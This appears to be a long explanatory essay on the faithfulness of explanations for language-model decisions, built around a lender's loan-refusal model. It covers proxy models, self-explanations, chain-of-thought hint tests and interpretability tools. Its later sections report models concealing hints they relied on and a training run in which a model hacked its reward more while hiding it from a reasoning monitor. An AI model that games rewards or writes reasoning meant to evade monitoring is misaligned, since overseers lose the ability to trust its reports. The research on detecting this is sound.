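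The threshold is also relative, so if direct LIME predicts the target only 80% of the time, a proxy needs just 72%. A formula can also score well without identifying any of the right words. Suppose GPT-4o still answers "deny" on 85% of the altered copies. A formula that contains no words and always predicts "deny" is then right 85% of the time. If the direct formula is right 90% of the time, the formula with no words has 94% of its fidelity, which is enough to pass. A similar effect may explain why LIME predicted Qwen 0.5B's own answers 98.8% of the time, compared with 91% for the 7B model. The 0.5B model probably gives nearly the same answer whatever words remain.

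It is more informative to compare what each part of the text does to the two models, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did at Meta. They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage. For every question they computed

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

and then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far ℓ moved. For each pair of models they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line through the other's accounts for. The median was 0.72 for the answers themselves, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall. LIME usually works on single words, where the models had least in common.

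The 0.72 for agreement on answers is inflated because most of it comes from both models separating true statements from false ones. This makes the models seem to agree much more on answers than on reasons. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, r² dropped to about 0.2 for answers, while it was above 0.5 for sentence effects. Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a proxy, since the pairs that agreed most on answers were nearly always the pairs that agreed most on sentence effects, but it is much less useful for judging whether to trust a particular explanation.

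Chlenski and colleagues found a better sign that a proxy will agree with the large model. They used Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o and picked out the third of the questions on which Qwen's answer depended most heavily on a single sentence. On these, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the remaining questions the figure was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help tell the two groups apart. An analyst can compute this sign from the proxy alone, for almost nothing, and Liu and colleagues could add it to their checks. Part of the success is trivial, since choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's top sentence 63% of the time on the same third. The sign also works poorly when the answer is "false", which often depends on something the passage leaves out. A loan refused for lack of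 proof of income is a similar case, because there is no sentence to delete.

The experiment supports the rule of querying the target whenever the models disagree. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on the favourable third, compared with 66–80% when both gave the same wrong answer. A proxy therefore can't reliably explain an error it doesn't share, so a developer looking for mistakes that only the target makes will have to query the target itself.

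Agreement between small and large models looked much better in earlier results. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, deleted sentences from Wikipedia passages and measured how much this lowered the probability a model gave to Llama 70B's original answer. The effects on Llama 70B had a correlation of 0.94 with those on an 8B model of the same family, and 0.88 with those on a 1B model. The Meta figures are squared correlations, and on that scale these are 0.88 and 0.77. Using models from the same family is not enough to explain the difference, because Llama 8B and its larger relatives had a median of just 0.45 in the Meta data. The task is a likelier reason. The Wikipedia questions ask for a fact that a few sentences of the passage supply, so most competent readers would pick the same sentences. *AttriBoT* gives some evidence for this, since its approximations agreed more closely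 with the sentences that human annotators had marked than with Llama 70B's own attributions.

Agreement with people is a poor test of whether a small model can explain a large one. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) used an 8B Qwen model to explain answers by GPT-4o mini, then compared the explanations with words they had marked as influential in 50 exam questions. The small model's explanations scored 0.51 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen words. An older method that queried GPT-4o mini itself scored 0.37. The small model may well be better at finding the words that people consider important. But if GPT-4o mini had relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would have included that word and scored lower for it.

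Liu and colleagues warn that small and large models may diverge on problems that need very strong reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. They say their scheme then falls back on the large model, so the only effect is a smaller saving. This is true when the two models give different answers. But on a four-option question, a small model that guesses will still match the large one a quarter of the time, and the check will then accept an explanation of a guess as an explanation of the large model's reasoning.

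Nobody has run these comparisons on the strongest models of late 2026. The newest commercial targets in the Meta study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, date from 2025. The study could not include Claude or GPT-5 because their makers don't give customers the probabilities that the method needs. Customers can still count how often a proxy gives the same answer as those models, but this is weaker evidence.

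### Using the proxy only to choose where to look

The safest way to use a proxy is to narrow the search with it, then derive the explanation from the target model. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu and colleagues use the proxy to narrow the search from paragraphs to sentences to words, which makes LIME workable on long documents. They then run LIME on the target, varying only the remaining words and leaving the rest of the document in place.

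On contracts, with GPT-4o as the target, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proxy to narrow the search scored 0.481 on the deletion test. Using GPT-4o for the narrowing as well scored 0.489, so the proxy barely reduced quality. Explaining the proxy alone scored 0, even with 10,000 altered copies instead of the usual 1,000. Plain LIME on GPT-4o also scored 0, so this failure doesn't show that the two models rely on different words. The extra copies, though cheap to run on the proxy, didn't make up for having to search among thousands of words.

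The final scores describe the target's own behaviour, which removes the main objection to proxies, but the proxy can still omit something important. If it discards a clause that GPT-4o relied on, the clause stays fixed in every altered copy and can't appear in the explanation. *AttriBoT* gives an idea of how often this could happen. When Llama 8B chose ten passages for Llama 70B to examine, it missed 15% of those with an unusually large effect on the bigger model. Occasional omissions may be acceptable when a lender's developer is looking for faults in general, but they are less acceptable in a letter meant to give an applicant the main reasons for his refusal.

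### Tracing what an agent did

Using a proxy is easier to justify when the question is about a written record. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) used three open models of two to three billion parameters to trace the actions of agents running on GPT-4.1. An auditor might ask, for example, where the reservation number in a cancellation came from. Each proxy processes the log and compares the action the agent took with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question. Gradients then show which steps in the log most affect the proxy's preference between the two, and the software gives more weight to steps whose wording relates to the question.

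The best single proxy, Granite 3.3-2B, ranked the correct step first for 57% of questions, while Qwen3.5-2B did so for 38%. All three proxies together, with another language model to settle disagreements, found the correct step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model given the whole log. "Correct" means the step where the relevant information or rule first came into play, according to human-checked annotations. The paper distinguishes this from the causes inside GPT-4.1. The applicant whose payslip the bank's agent misread needs someone to find the step in the record where the wrong income entered his file, and a small model can look for it even if it doesn't resemble the agent's model.

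### Training a closer proxy

Liu and colleagues suggest that a little extra training could bring a proxy closer to its target, but they leave this to future work. The obvious method is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". That should raise the rate of agreement, and therefore the saving, but the student may not use the same words for the same reasons. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out that a student that learns only from outputs has to work out its own way of doing the task. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with a six-layer student called DistilGPT-2. Some of the teacher's mechanisms had shifted to the student's upper layers, while other components of the teacher had no direct counterpart in the student.

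Developers can train a student model to give answers similar to its teacher's, and for similar reasons. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) rewards the student for giving explanations like the teacher's, which also made its answers agree with the teacher's more often. The method needs explanations of the teacher, which the lender was trying to avoid paying for, although approximate ones computed in advance were enough. *Circuit Distillation* aligns the student's internal mechanisms with the teacher's, so it requires the teacher's parameters. None of these three papers tests whether a student can be used to explain a commercial language model.

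*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* is the closest attempt. It trains a small network on a target model's prompts and responses to tell the real pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given part of the response. After training, this second network explains new responses without querying the target. The paper describes the result as observational rather than causal. In the loan case, if nearly every applicant with high debts also has a poor credit grade, the collected refusals will fit both facts equally well, and only a query that changes one and keeps the other can show which the lender's model used.

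## Can a model explain itself, and do smaller models do it better?

The lender can also ask the model why its estimate was so low. Researchers call the answer a self-explanation. It takes one more query and is in plain English, whereas LIME needs about a thousand queries and returns a list of word scores. A self-explanation can also include conditions that such a list can't express, such as that the debts would have been acceptable with a longer employment record. But in the LendingClub study, Gemma-2-9B's answer about debt ratios conflicted with SHAP's measurements, so the lender needs a way to check a self-explanation before sending it to the applicant.

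### Before or after the answer

If the lender asks for a decision and then a reason, the reason can't have affected the decision. The model writes the reason as it writes any text, by computing likely next tokens, and the text it continues now includes the word "deny". A plausible reason to refuse such an applicant is a likely continuation, whether or not it matches the computation that produced "deny". The explanation may still be accurate, because the attention step can draw on numbers the network computed while processing the application, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will be.

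*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model explained its own working incorrectly. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

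A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm may first write that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. The written 13 becomes part of the input for every later token, which a model needs if it can't do the whole calculation in one pass. A chain of thought can still be incomplete, because the model may use facts that it never writes down. The answer may also be almost certain before the model writes any reasoning.

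### The hidden-hint test

Suppose someone adds a line to the loan file: "The branch manager would refuse this one." If the model switches from "approve" to "deny" and its reasoning discusses only income and debts, the reasoning has left out something that changed the decision. Researchers run this test with exam questions:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
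2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. They keep only the questions on which the answer changes to C.
4. They count how many of the new chains of thought mention the hint. Usually another language model does the reading.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on the new question too. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

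In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They put an answer into the prompt as a hint. When the models adopted that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Anthropic's hints in tests of this kind include invented metadata that lists the answer, grading code that reveals it, and a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to it, which is where failing to acknowledge the hint would matter most.

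These percentages are less reliable than they look. A model that is unsure between B and C may switch by chance, and the test then counts it as hiding a hint that had no effect. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the correction always works. The result also depends on the choice of hints. In another test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning. Newer models also often ignore hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time, so step 3 can leave only a small and possibly unusual set of answers to study.

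The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains more exactly what Turpin's experiment tested. If the question affected the answer only through the chain of thought, two prompts that led to similar reasoning should lead to the same answer. The answers differed, so the hint must have affected the answer by some route other than the chain of thought. This doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, since the reasoning and the hint could both have contributed.

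### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions. Changing a step must be able to change the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, the text must include every important cause, and the steps must be sound. They are less strict about soundness, since a model may really have reasoned badly. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint the model used fails the third condition. Chains of thought can also fail in other ways. For example, a model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 but later use the correct length, 13, when it adds up the sides, so the total came from a calculation it never wrote down.

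They suspect that the transformer architecture is part of the cause. The network computes many things in parallel, but a text can follow only one line of reasoning at a time. For instance, a model may recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also recognise the problem from its training data, but write down only one of these. Much of the evidence for this comes from small models such as Llama 2 7B.

To find out how many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway, they had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers. It classified 21.7% as having central claims that hold only if the text is a true account of the model's computation. In the first version of the paper (2025), that figure was 24.4%, and the share for autonomous systems was 63%, compared with 38% in the new version. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but both versions find the assumption common.

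Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. Any short text about a computation with billions of steps has to leave things out. They ran the hidden-hint test on three models with three to eight billion parameters, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had affected it even though it didn't mention the hint.

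They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses adopt the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint and k = 16, Gemma 3 4B reached about 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the right option, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than false. But 0.9 is a generous figure. If only 17 of 128 responses mention the hint, the formula already gives 0.91 for k = 16. The applicant gets one letter, and at that rate there would be an 87% chance that it left the hint out.

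Zaman and Srivastava help to reconcile the two papers with their finding that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. In the loan case, the branch manager's remark might lead the model to write at length about the debts, and that passage might then lead to "deny". The text would correctly show that the argument about debts led to the refusal, but omit why the model made that argument. This may be good enough for a developer debugging the model's reasoning, but a regulator wants to know about the remark. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but hold that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

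METR suggested that the hints in these tests were too easy, since a model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some requiring several steps of arithmetic to decipher, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. It counted a chain of thought as faithful if the text either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't decipher the clue without a chain of thought, METR found three plausible cases of unfaithfulness.

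The definition is lenient, since a model passes even if it claims to have seen the numbers in a dream, as long as it then does the arithmetic openly. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, and this may have made them mention the clues more often. Still, three in 21,272 is so low that the main conclusion probably holds: if a model needs to write something down in order to use it, the text will usually show it.

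A lender's worst cases probably involve clues that a model can use without reasoning. An applicant's race, or a postcode that suggests it, could tip the decision without the model mentioning it. METR did find that another model, OpenAI's o3, could tell from the chain of thought 99% of the time that the first model had used a clue, even when the clue needed no reasoning. But those problems were too hard for the first model, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was itself suspicious. A loan refusal with two plausible reasons would be less suspicious because it looks much like any other refusal.

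The papers agree on a good deal despite their opposing titles. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and METR warns against taking them at face value. A developer who reads thousands of them can learn a lot even if many are incomplete, but the applicant has only the one for his own application and can't tell whether it is complete.

### Predicting the model's next answer

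Knowing the real reason for one decision should help someone predict the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test explanations without planting hints. Suppose the model refuses the applicant and explains that his debts are too high for his income. An observer who believes this will expect the model to approve a similar applicant with half the debts, and to refuse one who differs only in job title. If the explanation makes such predictions more accurate, it contains some information about how the model decides.

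The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. It divides the accuracy that the explanation adds by the largest amount it could have added:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of the model's answers without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A rise from 50% to 65% also gives 0.30, so models that are easy to predict can be compared with models that are hard to predict. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanation made predictions worse.

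Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with subjects including heart disease, income, staff turnover and driverless-car dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, so the models never had to judge the kind of broken text that LIME produces. Five language models served as observers, and explanations from all 18 models helped them, with an average NSG between 11% and 37%. With Qwen 3 32B's explanations, the observers' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of 36%.

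Mayne and colleagues compare this to LIME. A self-explanation is in effect a surrogate in words. The observer applies it to nearby cases, and NSG measures its fidelity. NSG has the same weakness as any fidelity measure, because an explanation can predict the model's answers well and still give the wrong reason.

Part of the gain may also come without insight into the model, because observers with no explanation predicted too often that a small change in the case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases, depending on the observer. With an explanation, this fell to 12–20%. A confident paragraph supporting the original answer might have this effect even if its details were wrong. Better observers also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%, while Qwen 3 32B as an observer went from 65.0% to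 76.9%, or about 34%. The strongest models of late 2026 might gain less still, since they could work out more of the answers unaided.

NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driverless-car dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

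That example suggests an unstated preference about gender, but the researchers found no general pattern. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead all five observers when the two cases differed in race, sex or age, but a difference in education did raise the risk. This is only mildly reassuring for lending, because a bias that affects only borderline applicants rarely reverses a yes-or-no answer, so the test would hardly detect it. Bowen and colleagues found the racial gap in mortgage approvals from approval rates over many applications.

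### Would another model's explanation do as well?

If a self-explanation helps because the model knows something about itself, an explanation by a different model should help less. Mayne and colleagues tested this by showing the observers an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

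An outside model that had seen a single answer therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so a lender could have another company's model write the explanations and lose little on average. It also means that most of the information in a self-explanation is general knowledge about how a capable model judges such cases, and only a small part comes from access to the model's own workings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* showed that language models make similar judgements and similar mistakes, so one model's reasons are often a fair guess at another's.

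The small remainder matters most when a model decides for an unusual reason. In one case from the study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay, junior post, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted the answer correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. Similarly, if a model refused an applicant for an odd reason, an outside explainer would probably give him an ordinary one.

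The outside models in this test had very little information to work with. By contrast, LIME queries the target hundreds of times, and some explainers read a model's internal states. An outside model with either kind of access might well match or beat a self-explanation, but the experiment didn't cover this.

Explanations can also serve as worked examples in a prompt, where those written by another model may be preferable. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from an external model often improved accuracy on classification tasks, while the benefit of self-written ones depended more on which examples the researchers picked. These results show how useful the explanations are to a model, but an explanation can help a model do a task without describing how any model did it.

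### Asking for an edit that reverses the answer

The applicant may care less about why he was refused than about what would have got him approved. The lender can ask the model for a small change to the application that would reverse its decision. This counterfactual self-explanation is much more practical than a paragraph of reasons, because the lender can test it with one more query. If the model proposes cutting the debts from 31,000 to 20,000, the lender makes that change, runs the application again and sees whether the answer is now "approve".

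*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own label with as small an edit as possible, and then classified the edited version afresh. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The score is the flip rate, which is the share of edits that changed the label.

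Larger models had much higher flip rates, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. Each doubling of the parameters went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Going from one billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points. The smallest models therefore often fail at this task, and their edits would make poor advice for an applicant.

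A high flip rate is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful", an edit that would change the answer of nearly any competent classifier. The model can do this without identifying which words led to its first verdict, as long as it can write what a negative review would say. Larger models write such edits better and classify them more consistently, and both raise the flip rate.

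The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to identify the key reasons for its answer, then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. The explanations looked more like a person's but were less faithful, so a lender who judged prompts by how sensible the explanations looked would have chosen the worse one. Keeping the original classification in the same conversation worked best, with the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

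*FaithLM* (2024) proposes a similar test for reasons in prose. Suppose a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and it answers "no", giving the reason that similar poles repel. The tester adds the opposite claim, that similar poles attract, to the prompt and asks again. If the answer changes to "yes", the original reason counts as faithful. This works even for reasons that don't appear in the input, which can't be tested by deleting words. But if a model follows whatever the prompt states, almost any relevant reason would pass, so the test may partly measure how easily the prompt changes the model's answers.

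### Does size help?

Very small models also explain themselves badly on Mayne and colleagues' measure, but on this measure increasing model size soon stops helping. The table gives NSG and the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36% | 7.4% |
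| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 7.8% |

In the Qwen family, NSG rose with every step in size. Gemma's NSG levelled off much sooner, and its four-billion-parameter model had the highest NSG of all 18 models, at 36.5%. The proprietary families showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues probably overstate the harm when they call the cases in the last column highly misleading, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without any explanation, and some in which the model's own answers vary at random.

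Other researchers have reached different conclusions about model size, largely because they measured different things. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tests whether the answer changes when parts of a chain of thought are altered or removed. *Verbosity tradeoffs and the impact of scale on the faithfulness of LLM self-explanations* (Siegel et al., 2025) inserts single words into the input and checks whether the explanation reflects the ones that affected the answer.

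| Study | What counts as faithful | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit reverses its answer | Strong improvement |
| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation helps others predict the model | Improvement among small models, then no clear trend |
| Siegel and colleagues | The explanation reflects inserted words that mattered | Improvement |
| Lanham and colleagues | The answer depends on the chain of thought | Best at 13 billion parameters, worse above and below |

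The main evidence that large models explain themselves less faithfully comes from Lanham and colleagues, who tested one proprietary family of models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raises the main objection. If a large model can solve a problem without written reasoning, removing its reasoning won't change the answer. The model then scores as unfaithful because it is good at the task, even though its text might accurately describe how it solved the problem. A low score on this measure therefore shows a lack of evidence for faithfulness but doesn't prove unfaithfulness.

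The measure is still relevant to the choice between a small model and a large one. METR's results with clues and Lanham's with deletions both suggest that a model relies more on its chain of thought when the task is hard for it. On a moderately difficult problem, a smaller model may need its written steps while a larger one could do without them, so the smaller model's text would be better evidence of how it got the answer. But the smaller model might also understand the problem less well, in which case its text would accurately record bad reasoning.

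Nobody has shown that a lender would get more faithful explanations by choosing a smaller model. For a simple yes-or-no judgement on a short record, a model with four billion parameters may explain itself about as well as a far larger one, but below that size the explanations quickly get worse. The lender should choose a measure of faithfulness that fits his purpose before comparing models, because the choice can change their ranking. Dhaini and colleagues found that two such measures could give substantially different results for the same set of explanations.

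Mayne and colleagues also compared reasoning models' chains of thought with the short explanations they write for the user. For the Qwen 3 models, observers predicted the model's behavior better from the explanation. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the important points may have been easier to find in the explanations. This suggests that a lender who has both texts could better predict what the model will do next from the short explanation.

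### Training that changes what a model writes

Developers would like to train models to explain themselves faithfully, but they can reward only what they can measure. According to Barez and colleagues, attempts to train for faithful chains of thought have partly succeeded, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible reasons that had not caused the answer. A careless reward can also make matters worse, because a model penalised for writing about something bad can avoid the penalty by doing it without writing about it.

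This happened by accident in a small training run at Google, the company behind *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. A penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

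As a rough calculation, if the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would see slightly fewer hacks, even though the model was hacking more.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks in the other run, although this evidence comes from one small run. The result also fits an earlier OpenAI experiment described by Barez and colleagues, in which models whose reward depended on a monitor of their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while still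 misbehaving.

A bank could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its compliance team finds chains of thought that mention an applicant's neighbourhood, and the bank trains the model until they no longer do. The letters to applicants would then list only income, debts and credit history, but the neighbourhood might still affect the decisions. To find out, the bank would have to change the address in a set of applications and compare the model's answers.

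## If the inside of a model is simplified for study, is the result still true of the model?

Changing the addresses in a set of applications doesn't show a bank how the network gets from an address to a lower estimate, or whether it would react the same way to the name of a local school. To find out, researchers study the computation inside the network. That computation is too complicated to read, so they first build a simpler version, and what they learn from it may be false of the original.

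### Neurons, features and superposition

After each attention step, a transformer processes every token separately in a layer of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the token's numbers, using its own weights. In the simplest design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. The numbers a network computes for a particular text are called its activations, and they change from text to text while the parameters stay the same.

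A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read than if one neuron responded to debt and another to neighbourhoods. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call these concepts features, although Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the notion is still fuzzy.

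Suppose a network must store three features in only two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for debt, (−0.5, 0.87) for income and (−0.5, −0.87) for postcode. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If the text mentions only debt, the check gives 1 for debt and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the information is lost, so the scheme works only if few features are present at a time. Nobody can tell what the first number stands for by watching it alone, because all three features change it.

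### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It has many more features than the activation has numbers, and it rewrites the activation x as a sum in which only a few features take part:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the sum, along with a penalty for active features that keeps nearly all the a's at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name such as "debt".

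The names researchers give to features are guesses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that they made many mistakes even with simple addition, where they could later check every case. For example, they thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The features may also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features so they could count how many an SAE recovered. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

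### Drawing a graph for one answer

An SAE describes what the activations contain but not how the network computes one set of activations from another. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders trained on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters had features at least as interpretable as those of SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic then developed the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

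Ameisen and colleagues use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one answer:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder on the target model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for any one token.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model.
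3. For the prompt in question, they copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
4. They compute how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
5. They remove the weakest parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then they group similar features by hand.

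After step 3, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error nodes make up any difference between the two, so this match is not evidence that the replacement is accurate. Without the error nodes, the replacement matches the original much less closely. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%.

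Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that makes the model write "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

Since the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies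 the state as a step towards its answer, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, several groups have rebuilt the method for open models of one to four billion parameters and reproduced many of the findings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how a model answers the same kind of question without training a replacement. They found small sets of ordinary neurons that handle a step such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. They conclude that describing a computation takes about as few MLP neurons as SAE features. If so, researchers could avoid many of the problems with replacements by studying the model's own neurons.

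The Dallas example is a success that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

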